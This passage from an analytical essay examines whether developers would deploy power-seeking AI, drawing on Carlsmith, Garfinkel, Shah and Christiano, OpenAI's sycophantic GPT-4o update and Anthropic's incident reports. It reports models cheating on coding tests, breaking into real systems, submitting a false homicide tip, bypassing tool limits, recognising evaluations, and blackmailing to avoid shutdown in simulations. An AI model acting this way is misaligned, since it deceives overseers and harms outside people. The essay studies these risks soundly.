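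To show how strong the attraction might be, Carlsmith imagines that scientists have engineered chimpanzees much cleverer than people. The chimps live in a laboratory and, given the right rewards of food and entertainment, will design vaccines, plan election campaigns and find cures for cancer. They do not care about helping humans for its own sake, and in some circumstances they would take power for themselves. Then a pandemic like Covid-19 breaks out. Carlsmith thinks it would become steadily harder to avoid using the chimps, even for people who knew the risk. Those who refused would lose elections and fall behind their competitors, and each use would give the chimps a little more influence over the outside world.

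The example is persuasive about the temptation, but it doesn't answer Garfinkel's main argument because it assumes that ability and goals are separate from the start, which he disputes. The chimps already have their own desires, presumably inherited from their ancestors, and the scientists use food to get them to apply their abilities. An AI system has no desires before its training, and Garfinkel would say that training it to design vaccines for people is part of what gives it its goals.

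Carlsmith's more ordinary example supports his point better. Someone hires a contractor called Bob, who works for the money. Bob does good work because he is paid for it, has no access to the company's bank account, and would get into trouble for stealing. He is useful without sharing his employer's goals. If he became much better at hacking or avoiding detection, he might become unsafe while remaining just as useful. An AI system could be like Bob if training taught it to do whatever earns a high score and people controlled the scoring. Developers could then tell from its good work that it responds to incentives, but they would know much less about what it would do without them.

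### Behaving well to get the job

A misaligned system might also be useful because it is trying to get deployed. Bostrom described a "treacherous turn," in which an AI behaves well in testing and waits. Carlsmith adds that if deployment would give such a system influence, it has reason not only to avoid alarming people but also to be as useful as possible, since usefulness persuades people to deploy it. It would even have an incentive to appeal to people's concern about how they treat it, whether or not that concern was justified.

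A crude version of this can appear without a very sophisticated machine, as it did in a simulation of evolution that Carlsmith describes in a note. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to keep digital organisms from reproducing too fast. After each mutation, the program measured the organism's rate of reproduction in a separate test environment and deleted any that reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop reproducing during it. Ofria then randomised the test's inputs to make it harder to recognise. The organisms evolved to perform certain tasks only some of the time, so some of them passed the test and then reproduced faster.

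The organisms had no plans and didn't know that anyone was testing them. Ofria's test deleted the organisms it caught, so the ones that remained were good at not getting caught. A company that trains many versions of a model and keeps those that pass its tests applies a similar pressure, though it can also look for the trick, as Ofria did. Garfinkel's case for optimism rested on selection for good behaviour, so its strength depends on whether developers select for good behaviour or for good test results.

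### How human feedback made chatbots sell

Language models have since provided evidence on both arguments, and the early evidence favoured Garfinkel's. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had learned to predict the next word of human writing. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might reply with a list of similar requests, since such requests often appear together in text. Carlsmith noted in 2021 that GPT-3 had absorbed a good deal of basic medicine, but that users had trouble extracting it because its training had not rewarded being useful to them. He suggested that a lack of something like alignment was already limiting the product's usefulness.

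OpenAI's researchers then trained versions of the model on human feedback. People wrote sample answers and ranked the model's attempts, and the model learned to produce the kind of answer they ranked highly. The resulting models were called InstructGPT. In a 2022 paper, Long Ouyang and colleagues reported that people preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Training on what people wanted mattered more to them than a hundredfold increase in size. ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained in a similar way, followed in November 2022 and turned language models into a mass-market product.

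This is close to what we would expect from the cleaning robot example. The abilities came first and sold modestly, and then a technique that safety researchers had helped develop made them far more valuable. Companies have since paid for a great deal of such work without anyone having to persuade them on moral grounds. In the post *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones.

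But human feedback teaches a model to produce what people approve of, and people like flattery. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version praised poor ideas and encouraged users' anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. The following week, the company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version had looked good in standard tests, and users in a trial had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery in its release process and went ahead.

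Garfinkel can point out that the fault was obvious, that it made the product worse, and that OpenAI withdrew the update in less than a week. But the update reached the public because it was attractive in the way Carlsmith described. It had good scores and satisfied users, and only a few experts felt a vague unease. The technique that made the models marketable had also produced the fault. Customers could not be relied on to reject a flattering model either. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a less effusive successor that August, so many people complained that the company brought the old model back for paying subscribers within days.

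The update might well have stayed in place if it had made the model only slightly more flattering. A small bias towards telling people what they want to hear would fall in Garfinkel's valley, because it is hard to see in any one conversation but could still affect many decisions when hundreds of millions of people ask for advice.

### Known faults in released models

The flattering update might have been an oversight. Gaming of tests is better evidence for Carlsmith, because developers and outside testers described the fault before or at the time of release. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it reported in the system card, a document on the model's abilities and safety, that the model sometimes cheated at programming. When it had to write code that passed certain tests, it occasionally wrote code that returned the expected answers instead of solving the problem,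 or changed the tests. Programmers bought it anyway because it was very good at the rest of the job. Three months later, Anthropic advertised its next models as 65% less likely to take such shortcuts on tasks that were susceptible to them. Customers evidently cared about the cheating, as Garfinkel would predict, but it had not kept the earlier model off the market, and the new models still cheated sometimes.

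OpenAI's GPT-5 followed the same pattern in August 2025. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined it before release. METR reports in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that an automated review of the model's reasoning detected many cases of cheating. The review also helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose to hide its abilities, which would have been a far more worrying kind of deception.

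By 2026 the cheating had more serious consequences. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. The instructions said the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but an outside firm had mistakenly left the tests connected to the internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for other cases and found none as serious.

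At first, Anthropic more or less blamed all this on the outside firm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, about its letter to Congress, which attributed the incidents to the misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Anthropic later walked the letter back, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The company adds that it had described both faults in earlier system cards.

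The second fault counts against Garfinkel's argument. His dust-removing robot was unsaleable because it would do harmful things in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic found a milder form of the same tendency in models that it went on selling, because they did not do harm often enough, or in the wrong places, to spoil the product. That motive is an inference, since a company rarely says that it released a faulty model because the model was useful, but it is hard to think of another.

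Companies even allow for such faults in their own reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes separate claims that the expected harm from "known misalignment" is low and that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. The company is therefore claiming that its models' known faults will do little damage, without claiming that the models have the right goals in every respect. That may be a sensible standard, as it is for human employees, but it differs from the one in Garfinkel's example, where a product that failed to clean the house stayed in the laboratory.

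The report also rates outside use as less likely than internal use to lead to a catastrophe from such faults. This matters for Garfinkel's argument because customers cannot reject a model that a company uses only for its own research. The engineers who use it can judge it better than most customers can, but they also have more to gain from a model that is brilliant and occasionally dishonest. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) reflects the same concern. This pilot study, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, covers misalignment risks from agents that developers use internally.

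### Safe because they are weak

If models with known faults are in use, their limited capabilities may help explain why they have not done more harm. In METR's October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low as of July. This was their best guess, based mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

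Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. But if they are right, Garfinkel's filter has not done what he hoped. They attributed the low risk to the models' weakness, even though hundreds of millions of people find those models useful. If usefulness guaranteed good goals, they could have attributed the low risk to the models' good goals instead.

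That kind of reassurance weakens as models improve. A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also rested its judgement partly on the limited capabilities of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic has since raised its own rating of the risk from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal blog. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, again agrees that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe. It also says they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

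Neither side's evidence covers the fault that matters most, which is trying to gain lasting power over people. No product on the market has been shown to meet Carlsmith's definition. The success of human feedback shows that a model has to please the people who rate it and pay for it, but not that it would leave power alone if it could take it, because nobody has rated a model in that position. The record of flattery and cheating shows that companies will sell models with known faults. But flattering a user or faking a test result is not an attempt to gain lasting power, and even the break-ins served the narrow task that the models had been given.

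The closest evidence comes from simulations. In a 2026 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues recall experiments from 2025 in which models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. They add four new kinds of failure, including agents that secretly changed code or mislabelled transcripts to influence what would happen later. Resisting shutdown is one of the behaviours that instrumental convergence predicts. But researchers designed these scenarios to bring out bad behaviour, and a model may act differently when it suspects a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists among its limitations that the company's models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes. If so, they could behave worse in a contrived experiment than in ordinary use, or better in a safety test than they would with real power.

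## Would developers see the problems and fix them first?

Developers found the flattery and cheating in recent AI models while the damage was still small, and then worked on reducing both. In 2019, several researchers were fairly optimistic because they expected AI development in general to go this way. They accepted that some systems might have bad goals, but they thought the faults would appear first in systems too weak to do lasting harm, and that developers would correct them.

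AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, interviewed four of these researchers, including Shah, who had already questioned whether a superintelligence must have goals. In *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), he guessed that there was roughly a 90% chance that AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without further work by longtermists, who address such risks for the sake of the distant future.

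### Shah's 90%

The estimate leaves out deliberate misuse, as well as a future Shah still thought possible, in which people slowly hand the economy over to AI systems until they have no say in it. After Asya Bergal, one of the interviewers, posted the conversation on a forum, Shah told readers that on another day he might have said 80% or 95%, though probably not 70% or 99%. He was optimistic only by the standards of his field. One reader observed that a 10% chance of catastrophe is plenty of reason to work on the problem, and Shah thought the risk ought to be below 1%.

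Shah's main reason was gradual progress. If AI systems improve step by step, they should fail in small ways before they can fail in fatal ones. He expected researchers to learn from the small failures instead of patching the symptoms and releasing the system again. He also thought institutions would be careful, since extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else.

Shah's example of fairness supports his claim that researchers respond to visible problems. Someone noticed that AI systems were treating people unfairly, and a great deal of research on fairness followed. But companies kept using the systems in the meantime, which Shah thought was right because the benefits outweighed the harm. Deploying systems with a known fault while research continues may be acceptable when the fault is unfairness, but it would be a bad way to deal with a system that might seize power.

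Shah thought that if AI wiped people out, it would almost certainly have deceived them first, because people who saw the danger coming would turn the AI off. In that case, he would be very surprised if nobody had caught an earlier system deceiving people in some less harmful way. Someone would then investigate why that system had withheld information.

Shah gave less weight to a hunch that AI systems will become easier to understand as they improve. A program that only sorts photographs can rely on odd visual patterns that happen to work for them. A system that deals with the whole world should need concepts such as objects, causes and deception, for the same reasons people do. Researchers might then find the part of a network that responds to deception and watch it. One colleague replied that an honest system needs the concept of deception too, so finding it in a network does not show that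 the system is trying to deceive anyone. Shah agreed, and said he had meant only that the job might be easier than it looks.

Shah's last reason was that he, like Garfinkel, doubted the classic picture of a goal added to a separate intelligence. Shah thought trained systems were more like bundles of habits that had earned high scores. He thought people were like this too, and people can be talked into changing their goals. He said this lowered his confidence in the classic argument without giving him much reason to expect safety.

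Shah's optimism depended heavily on AI not improving in a sudden jump. If a system went from below human level to far above it within a week, he said, he would put the chance of doom at about 70%, though he trusted that number even less than his others. If the chance of such a jump were 10%, slightly above Garfinkel's estimate, it would account for 7 percentage points of risk, leaving 3 of the 10 points in Shah's estimate for gradual progress. He would then have to be about 97% sure that gradual progress ends safely. Shah did not do this calculation in the interview, but he later told readers that sudden jumps should perhaps add 5 points to his estimate. That makes the risk about 15% without further work by longtermists, and he put it at about 9% with that work.

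### Waiting for better evidence

Rohin Shah summarised all four interviews in his newsletter on alignment research. The researchers all thought sudden jumps were unlikely. They also thought that alignment would be easier to work on once people had more evidence about powerful AI, and that the wider machine learning community would then try to solve it.

Christiano estimated that AI risk reduced the expected value of the future by about 10%, and that a concerted effort could halve the loss. He thought the danger might never materialise, because there might be no real problem, a little effort might solve it, or developers might agree not to build the dangerous systems. He expected to change his mind mainly because of evidence from more powerful AI, such as a treacherous turn that did not end in catastrophe.

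Adam Gleave, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, thought AI researchers were neglecting safety problems because it seemed too early to work on them, and he expected the researchers to solve them eventually. An arms race would have worried him more. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued that safety work achieves much more once there is a concrete design to work on, and that about a hundred people were enough until then. He expected the wait to last centuries. Concrete designs now exist, much sooner than he expected, so by his own reasoning it is time for a larger effort.

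Garfinkel also expected smaller failures to come first. He said in his 2020 interview that people would presumably stop building systems that fail in the same horrible way, and noted that nobody had an example of such a failure yet.

Carlsmith used the term "warning shots" for failures that people can still correct and that reveal a danger before it is catastrophic. He thought there would probably be some, because weaker systems are worse at predicting when people will catch them. But he thought relying on warning shots would be overoptimistic, even if progress is gradual.

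### When the fix hides the fault

Developers can notice a problem and still fail to fix it, and an attempted fix can make the problem harder to see. Carlsmith gave the example of a system that its developers penalise for lying. The system may learn not to lie, or it may learn from the penalties which lies people detect and avoid only those.

Suppose a model gives 100 deceptive answers in every 10,000, and a detector catches 80 of them. If training removes only those 80, the detector will find no deception, although the model still gives 20 deceptive answers. This is an improvement, but the developers have lost their only evidence that the model is deceptive, and they may now trust it with more important work.

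The colleague who had questioned Shah about deception raised the same problem, suggesting that people might notice deception early and still be wrong about whether they had fixed it. Shah thought that after a few failures they would at least know to expect it. The colleague answered that AI would meanwhile be getting smarter, and that if a real fix took much longer than a partial one, only one person in charge of a big team would have to be wrong and release the system. Shah hoped that shareholders, governments and the rest of the team would restrain such a person, but he did not claim that this ruled the scenario out. He wrote in his newsletter that one likely source of his disagreement with more pessimistic researchers was that he expected the field to solve the problems, while they expected it to apply a "bandaid fix". He didn't know why their intuitions differed.

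Carlsmith's next reason was that more capable systems may give fewer warnings even if no one has made them safer. A system that understands what its developers are looking for can avoid doing it in front of them. Developers may then conclude from its better record that greater intelligence has fixed the earlier failures. People make the same mistake in Bostrom's story of the trucks and drones.

Developers may also have very little time to notice warning signs. Carlsmith suggested in a note that an AI system may need much the same understanding to see why power is useful as to see how to avoid getting caught. If so, the period in which AI systems seek power clumsily could be short or missing, even if AI improves gradually overall. This directly challenges Shah, who could not see why a system would succeed in deceiving people before others had tried and failed.

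The tests are already becoming less reliable. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, quotes Christiano as saying that AI systems can realise when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants.

### Warnings that people ignore

Carlsmith's remaining reason was that some developers will go ahead despite the problems. They may think the risk is lower than others do, or accept more of it for profit or power. He found it plausible that nearly every reasonably cautious developer will one day know that existing systems would seek power in some realistic circumstances, but that others will use those systems anyway. This would put pressure on the cautious developers to do the same.

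Carlsmith compared this with climate change. The first calculations of the greenhouse effect date from 1896. National and international leaders began to pay attention in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s. He wrote that the problem was still getting worse more than thirty years later.

A reviewer of his report objected that far fewer actors can build such AI systems than can emit carbon. This is a good objection, because governments can act faster when a problem has few sources. Nearly everyone burns fuel or buys things from people who do, whereas only a handful of companies can train the most capable AI models. In 1974, two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons, then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could damage the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments agreed to limit them. It helped that relatively few companies made these chemicals and that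 they could develop substitutes.

But Carlsmith expected the number of actors able to build dangerous AI to grow over time unless someone actively prevented it. Theft could speed this up. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano argues that AI companies should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, he says, China could steal a superintelligence while the companies were still developing it, and the companies would then be unable to slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong.

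A few holdouts also matter more with AI than with climate change. Cutting carbon emissions by nine-tenths would solve most of the climate problem, but a single careless AI company could cause a catastrophe even if every other company were careful.

Carlsmith himself listed other differences. Harm from AI may be more immediate and direct than harm from carbon, and it may be easier to say who caused it. Christiano doubts that people could easily identify the cause if a capable system were resisting them. In the lecture that Gibbs reported, Christiano said such a system could create confusion while a government was trying to shut it down, and people in the street might not know whether to blame the AI, the government or a technology company.

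The climate comparison shows that a warning can be clear and widely known and still not lead to enough action for decades. It is much weaker evidence that this is likely with AI, where the important developers are few enough that a government can easily contact most of them.

### A false tip in Philadelphia

Shah said in 2019 that studies of how people had dealt with problems in new technologies could change his mind. Since then, there have also been some such cases at AI companies.

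On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites and servers during evaluations and internal use. Its report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms it should have left alone, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the effects on the outside world were minimal, and considered the behaviour much less severe than the break-ins during its hacking tests.

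One of the forms was on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. It filled in the police form, suggesting that it might have information about one of the murders. The tip was marked as spam and never reached the police.

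The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, the date given in CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). That was 81 days after the event. Anthropic took more than two months to discover the tip, according to *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026), which cites TechCrunch.

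One of the break-ins took even longer to find. Anthropic first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests, and reported three incidents on 30 July. The search had missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Staff came across that set in August while gathering material to share with METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January.

This record partly supports Shah. The failures were small, and Anthropic found them, published them and told the agencies involved. By the end of August, it had also installed a program that watches for models trying to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The program blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The Philadelphia tip came before this program, so it doesn't show that the program fails. But the program might not have caught the tip anyway, because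 that model was supposed to be using web pages.

Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations after the October findings. This protects outside websites from the company's tests but does not change the models. It may also make the tests less like real use and easier for a model to recognise as tests.

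The company said that most of the incidents were forms of "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. It is also changing its training to make this less likely. It is hard to know in advance whether this will fix the cause or only reduce the symptoms. The cheating on programming tests is a reason for caution, since Anthropic cut it sharply in 2025 and still found a related fault in its models in 2026. If reports of persistence become rare, Claude may have learned either to stop at restrictions or to get around them in ways that the monitors miss.

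None of these incidents was an attempt to gain lasting power, so they are evidence only about whether developers notice and correct faults. So far developers have done so, but sometimes months late and without showing that they have removed the cause. With today's models, the harm to Philadelphia from that delay was one spam message.

### Shah and Christiano since 2019

Shah now leads work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. In an interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, recorded on 4 December 2025, he said that catastrophic misalignment was plausible but that no argument had persuaded him to expect it by default. Developers were training models by trial and error on tasks lasting a week at most, so he expected the models to learn to grab short-term rewards. He saw less reason to expect them to develop the ambitious long-term goals that would lead them to seek power. He still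 expected people to see problems coming.

Shah's account of how companies fix problems was less reassuring. He said that a model like Gemini, DeepMind's main AI model, has to satisfy perhaps a hundred requirements at once, and that a change meant to improve safety can interfere with other requirements in ways nobody predicted. He also said that DeepMind cares about safety but can do only a few things at a time, and that outsiders would do best to treat AI companies as "apathetic". When a problem appears after release, the company usually adjusts separate filters around the model instead of the model itself, because the filters are much easier to change. Shah acknowledged that filters cannot solve everything.

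In 2019, he doubted that researchers would settle for superficial fixes. They may still prefer to remove the cause of a problem, but he says the product makes that slow and difficult. He also expected DeepMind's case for Gemini's safety to rely on monitoring and control for some years, at least for misalignment and for use inside the company. That is a reasonable way to use a model whose goals are uncertain, but it falls short of seeing the problem and solving it before release.

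Christiano has become far more worried. He opened his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by claiming there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years," as quoted in Wells's *Driverless* (2026). By a takeover, he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He put the chance of this in the next year at about 10%, according to Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026). EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) gives his three-year estimate as near 50%, assuming AI companies take no proactive steps.

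These numbers do not measure the same thing as Christiano's 10% from 2019, which was a loss in the expected value of the future. A takeover might not kill everyone, though he thinks it would probably kill many people. Still, the change is large, and he attributes his alarm to recent events. In *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, Gibbs (2026) quotes him as saying that the previous three to six months had brought roughly what one might expect to see "shortly before something really bad would happen".

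In 2019, Christiano said that a treacherous turn that didn't cause a catastrophe would change his mind. The incidents of 2026 probably don't qualify, since the agents were mostly pursuing tasks that people had given them. But he is reacting to warnings, as the optimists of 2019 said people would. When he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September, he said that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

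He does not think the present method of finding and fixing faults will work for long. According to Patel, he expects that stopping models from gaming their scores and building better systems to grade them will help for the next few generations. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. He hopes AI systems will find a solution themselves while AI is improving very quickly. Shah also expects AI to speed up safety research about as much as it speeds up other research, but he worries that governments will not keep pace.

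Shah's interview took place before most of the incidents that alarmed Christiano, so it is not a reply to him. They differ most clearly on speed. People need time to search transcripts, retrain a model and agree on rules, and even gradual progress can be fast, as Shah acknowledged in 2019. In December 2025, he expected years to pass between the first automated AI researchers and a full explosion in AI capabilities. Christiano thinks there is a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, an AI able to overthrow a government could exist within a year. A delay of 81 days would take up more than a fifth of that year but would matter much less on Shah's schedule.

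## Why would anyone release a system that might also harm them?

Developers who cannot fix a fault in time can still keep the system in the laboratory, and they have a selfish reason to do so, because an AI that wipes out humanity would kill them too. Their incentives differ from those of a coal-fired power station's owner, who keeps the profit from burning coal and suffers only a tiny share of the warming. Carlsmith compares the situation to creating a doomsday virus, where everyone involved has a strong incentive to make sure the virus never gets out.

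This objection is hard to answer because it depends only on developers wanting to live. They don't have to be unusually clever or public-spirited. Economists often explain harmful business decisions by pointing out that someone else bears the harm, but that explanation seems to fail in the worst case, where the developers would be harmed too.

### Why Shah did not expect an arms race

Shah used a version of this argument in his 2019 interview with AI Impacts. Bergal asked whether competition would push people to build more powerful AI despite safety failures. Shah thought this was somewhat untrue and that the usual comparison with nuclear weapons was misleading, because a company that deploys a dangerous AI harms itself, while a country that uses a nuclear weapon does not.

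A reader found this confusing, because mutually assured destruction also means that both sides die. Shah then improvised a list of conditions for that kind of standoff: two sides compete, both are destroyed if both deploy the technology, and if only one deploys it, only the other is destroyed. He argued that the last condition gives each side a reason to race but does not hold for AI accidents, because a misaligned system released by either side destroys both.

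The reader replied that the nuclear standoff still shows that governments will endanger themselves for strategic reasons. Shah answered that they mostly do so when going first brings an advantage. If AI offers no such advantage, he thought, the nuclear precedent is very little evidence about AI, because the conditions differ. They ended up agreeing that the nuclear arms race is weak evidence that an AI race will start, but that if one did start, the nuclear standoff might again be a useful guide.

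Shah is right about a system that everyone knows to be fatal, and nobody would build his extreme case, an AI that has no use and only endangers the world. Real systems are useful, though, and nobody knows in advance which of them is fatal. His argument gets weaker as the apparent risk gets smaller. If a system has a 95% chance of working as intended, going first will probably bring an advantage without causing harm, which is the condition Shah said was missing.

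### What goes into the decision

Carlsmith treats release as a decision under uncertainty. He imagines people at a company or in a government who can release a system or do something else, such as test it further, retrain it or scrap it. The system will seek power if they release it, but they don't know that. Their choice depends on how likely they think it is to seek power, and on what they expect to gain or lose if it does and if it doesn't.

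Developers' estimate of the danger depends partly on how hard they have looked for faults, how good their tests are, and how closely those tests resemble real use. It also depends on whether the system is deceiving them and how much experience they have had with such faults. Earlier warning shots would help them judge the danger.

The possible gains include profit, power, prestige and cures for diseases. Developers may also want to keep up with a competitor, or to stop someone else from releasing a similar system first. Carlsmith adds the thrill of scientific progress, and cites Geoffrey Hinton's comment that the prospect of discovery is "too sweet". Developers could get some of these gains even from a misaligned system. A company could make money from it for years before anything went wrong. The company might also expect any trouble to be rare and easy to contain.

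The risk of lost sales, lawsuits and new regulations weighs against release, as do concern for other people and the developers' fear for themselves and their families. The objection relies on this fear, but it is only one of many considerations, and it matters only to the extent that developers believe a disaster could happen.

### Nine per cent for the firm, a tenth of one per cent for everyone else

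An invented example shows how far a firm's interests can diverge from society's. Suppose that a firm gains 100 if its system works and loses 1,000 if the system causes a disaster. If *p* is the chance of disaster, releasing the system pays on average as long as

100(1 − *p*) > 1,000*p*.

Suppose a firm gains 100 if its system works and loses 1,000 if the system causes a disaster. The firm expects to gain from releasing it whenever the probability of disaster, *p*, is below 100/1,100, or about 9%. Society gains more from a working system, say 1,000, because customers also benefit, but it loses 1,000,000 in a disaster. It therefore expects to gain only if *p* is below 1,000/1,001,000, or about 0.1%. At a risk of 5%, the firm expects to gain 45 and society expects to lose about 49,000. If ten firms each release a system with an independent 5% risk, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 −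 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

The two limits differ because the firm stands to lose only ten times what it could gain, while society stands to lose a thousand times as much. A low figure for the firm makes sense if it cares only about money, since a company cannot lose more than it owns. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that companies may give too little weight to catastrophic risks if they bear the cost only up to what they can pay.

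Shah's argument implies that this figure is too low, because directors can survive a bankruptcy but not human extinction. If purely selfish directors count their own deaths as a loss of 100,000, the firm's limit falls to about 0.1%, the same as society's.

But directors may also hope that AI will save their lives. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He gives this as a reason to want the benefits of AI for everyone, but a selfish person could reason the same way. If hope of a cure raises the directors' gain from 100 to 10,000, their limit rises back to about 9%.

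The example also assumes that the directors know the risk. If the true risk is 5% but they believe it is 0.05%, they will release the system even under the stricter limit.

The 40% figure depends on the firms' risks being independent. If all ten systems shared exactly the same fault, the chance of disaster would be 5%, which is still about fifty times society's limit.

### When one release adds little to the danger

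Carlsmith accepts that the threat to decision-makers makes AI different from climate change, where the harm to polluters themselves is usually small and delayed. But he argues that any one release may add little to the danger, either because that system is unlikely to misbehave or because it could do only limited damage. Small risks add up over many releases, and many systems that each take a little power could together cause a catastrophe that no single release would have caused. Developers would then be in much the same position as the owner of the power station, because holding back would barely improve their own chances of survival.

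He also doubts that people always refuse to risk their lives. Many have knowingly risked death for glory, military victory, an ideology or a scientific discovery. He therefore gives little weight to the argument that nobody will do something because it could kill them, especially if the risk seems small and the reward great. Self-preservation is a weaker safeguard than the objection assumes, though this doesn't show that the head of an AI company would take such a risk.

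The more developers there are, the more likely it is that one will underestimate the risk and deploy an unsafe system, even if most judge the risk correctly. Carlsmith compares this with the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimates the prize. Suppose ten firms develop similar systems with a true risk of 15%, and each will deploy only if it estimates the risk to be below 9%. If each firm independently has a one-in-five chance of making such a low estimate, the chance that at least one deploys is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

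The careless firms may also move faster because they spend less time on safety. Carlsmith worries that the least responsible developers could end up with the most powerful systems. But he notes that more responsible developers may also tend to have more money and talent, which would make this less likely.

### How a race changes the calculation

The firm in the example can choose for nothing to happen, but a firm with competitors may find that a rival releases a system if it doesn't. Suppose the firm's system has a 12% risk of disaster. Releasing it yields 88 − 120 = −32 on average, so the firm would rather that nobody released anything. But if it expects a rival to release a system with a 15% risk, it loses 150 on average by holding back, so it does better by releasing its own. Askell and colleagues mention this possibility in a footnote, and point out that it arises only if the company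 thinks the rival's system would be even worse for the company.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn ability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, calculated as ability minus safety, wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

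A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it, so the model includes Shah's point that the winner suffers from its own disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how able any team is, including itself. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, so its expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has made its own AI riskier by *ε*. The gain and the cost balance when

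*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. A larger *μ* increases it, because ability then matters more and cutting corners helps less.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own ability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when *μ* = 1, which means a team can make up for the widest possible gap in ability by dropping every precaution.

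| Number of teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Each team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Armstrong and colleagues found it surprising that information makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to compensate by taking risks. When every team's ability is public, the strongest team can be only as careful as its lead allows, so it has to cut safety to stay ahead of a close rival.

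Adding teams can reduce the risk if each team knows only its own ability and ability matters a great deal. With *μ* = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

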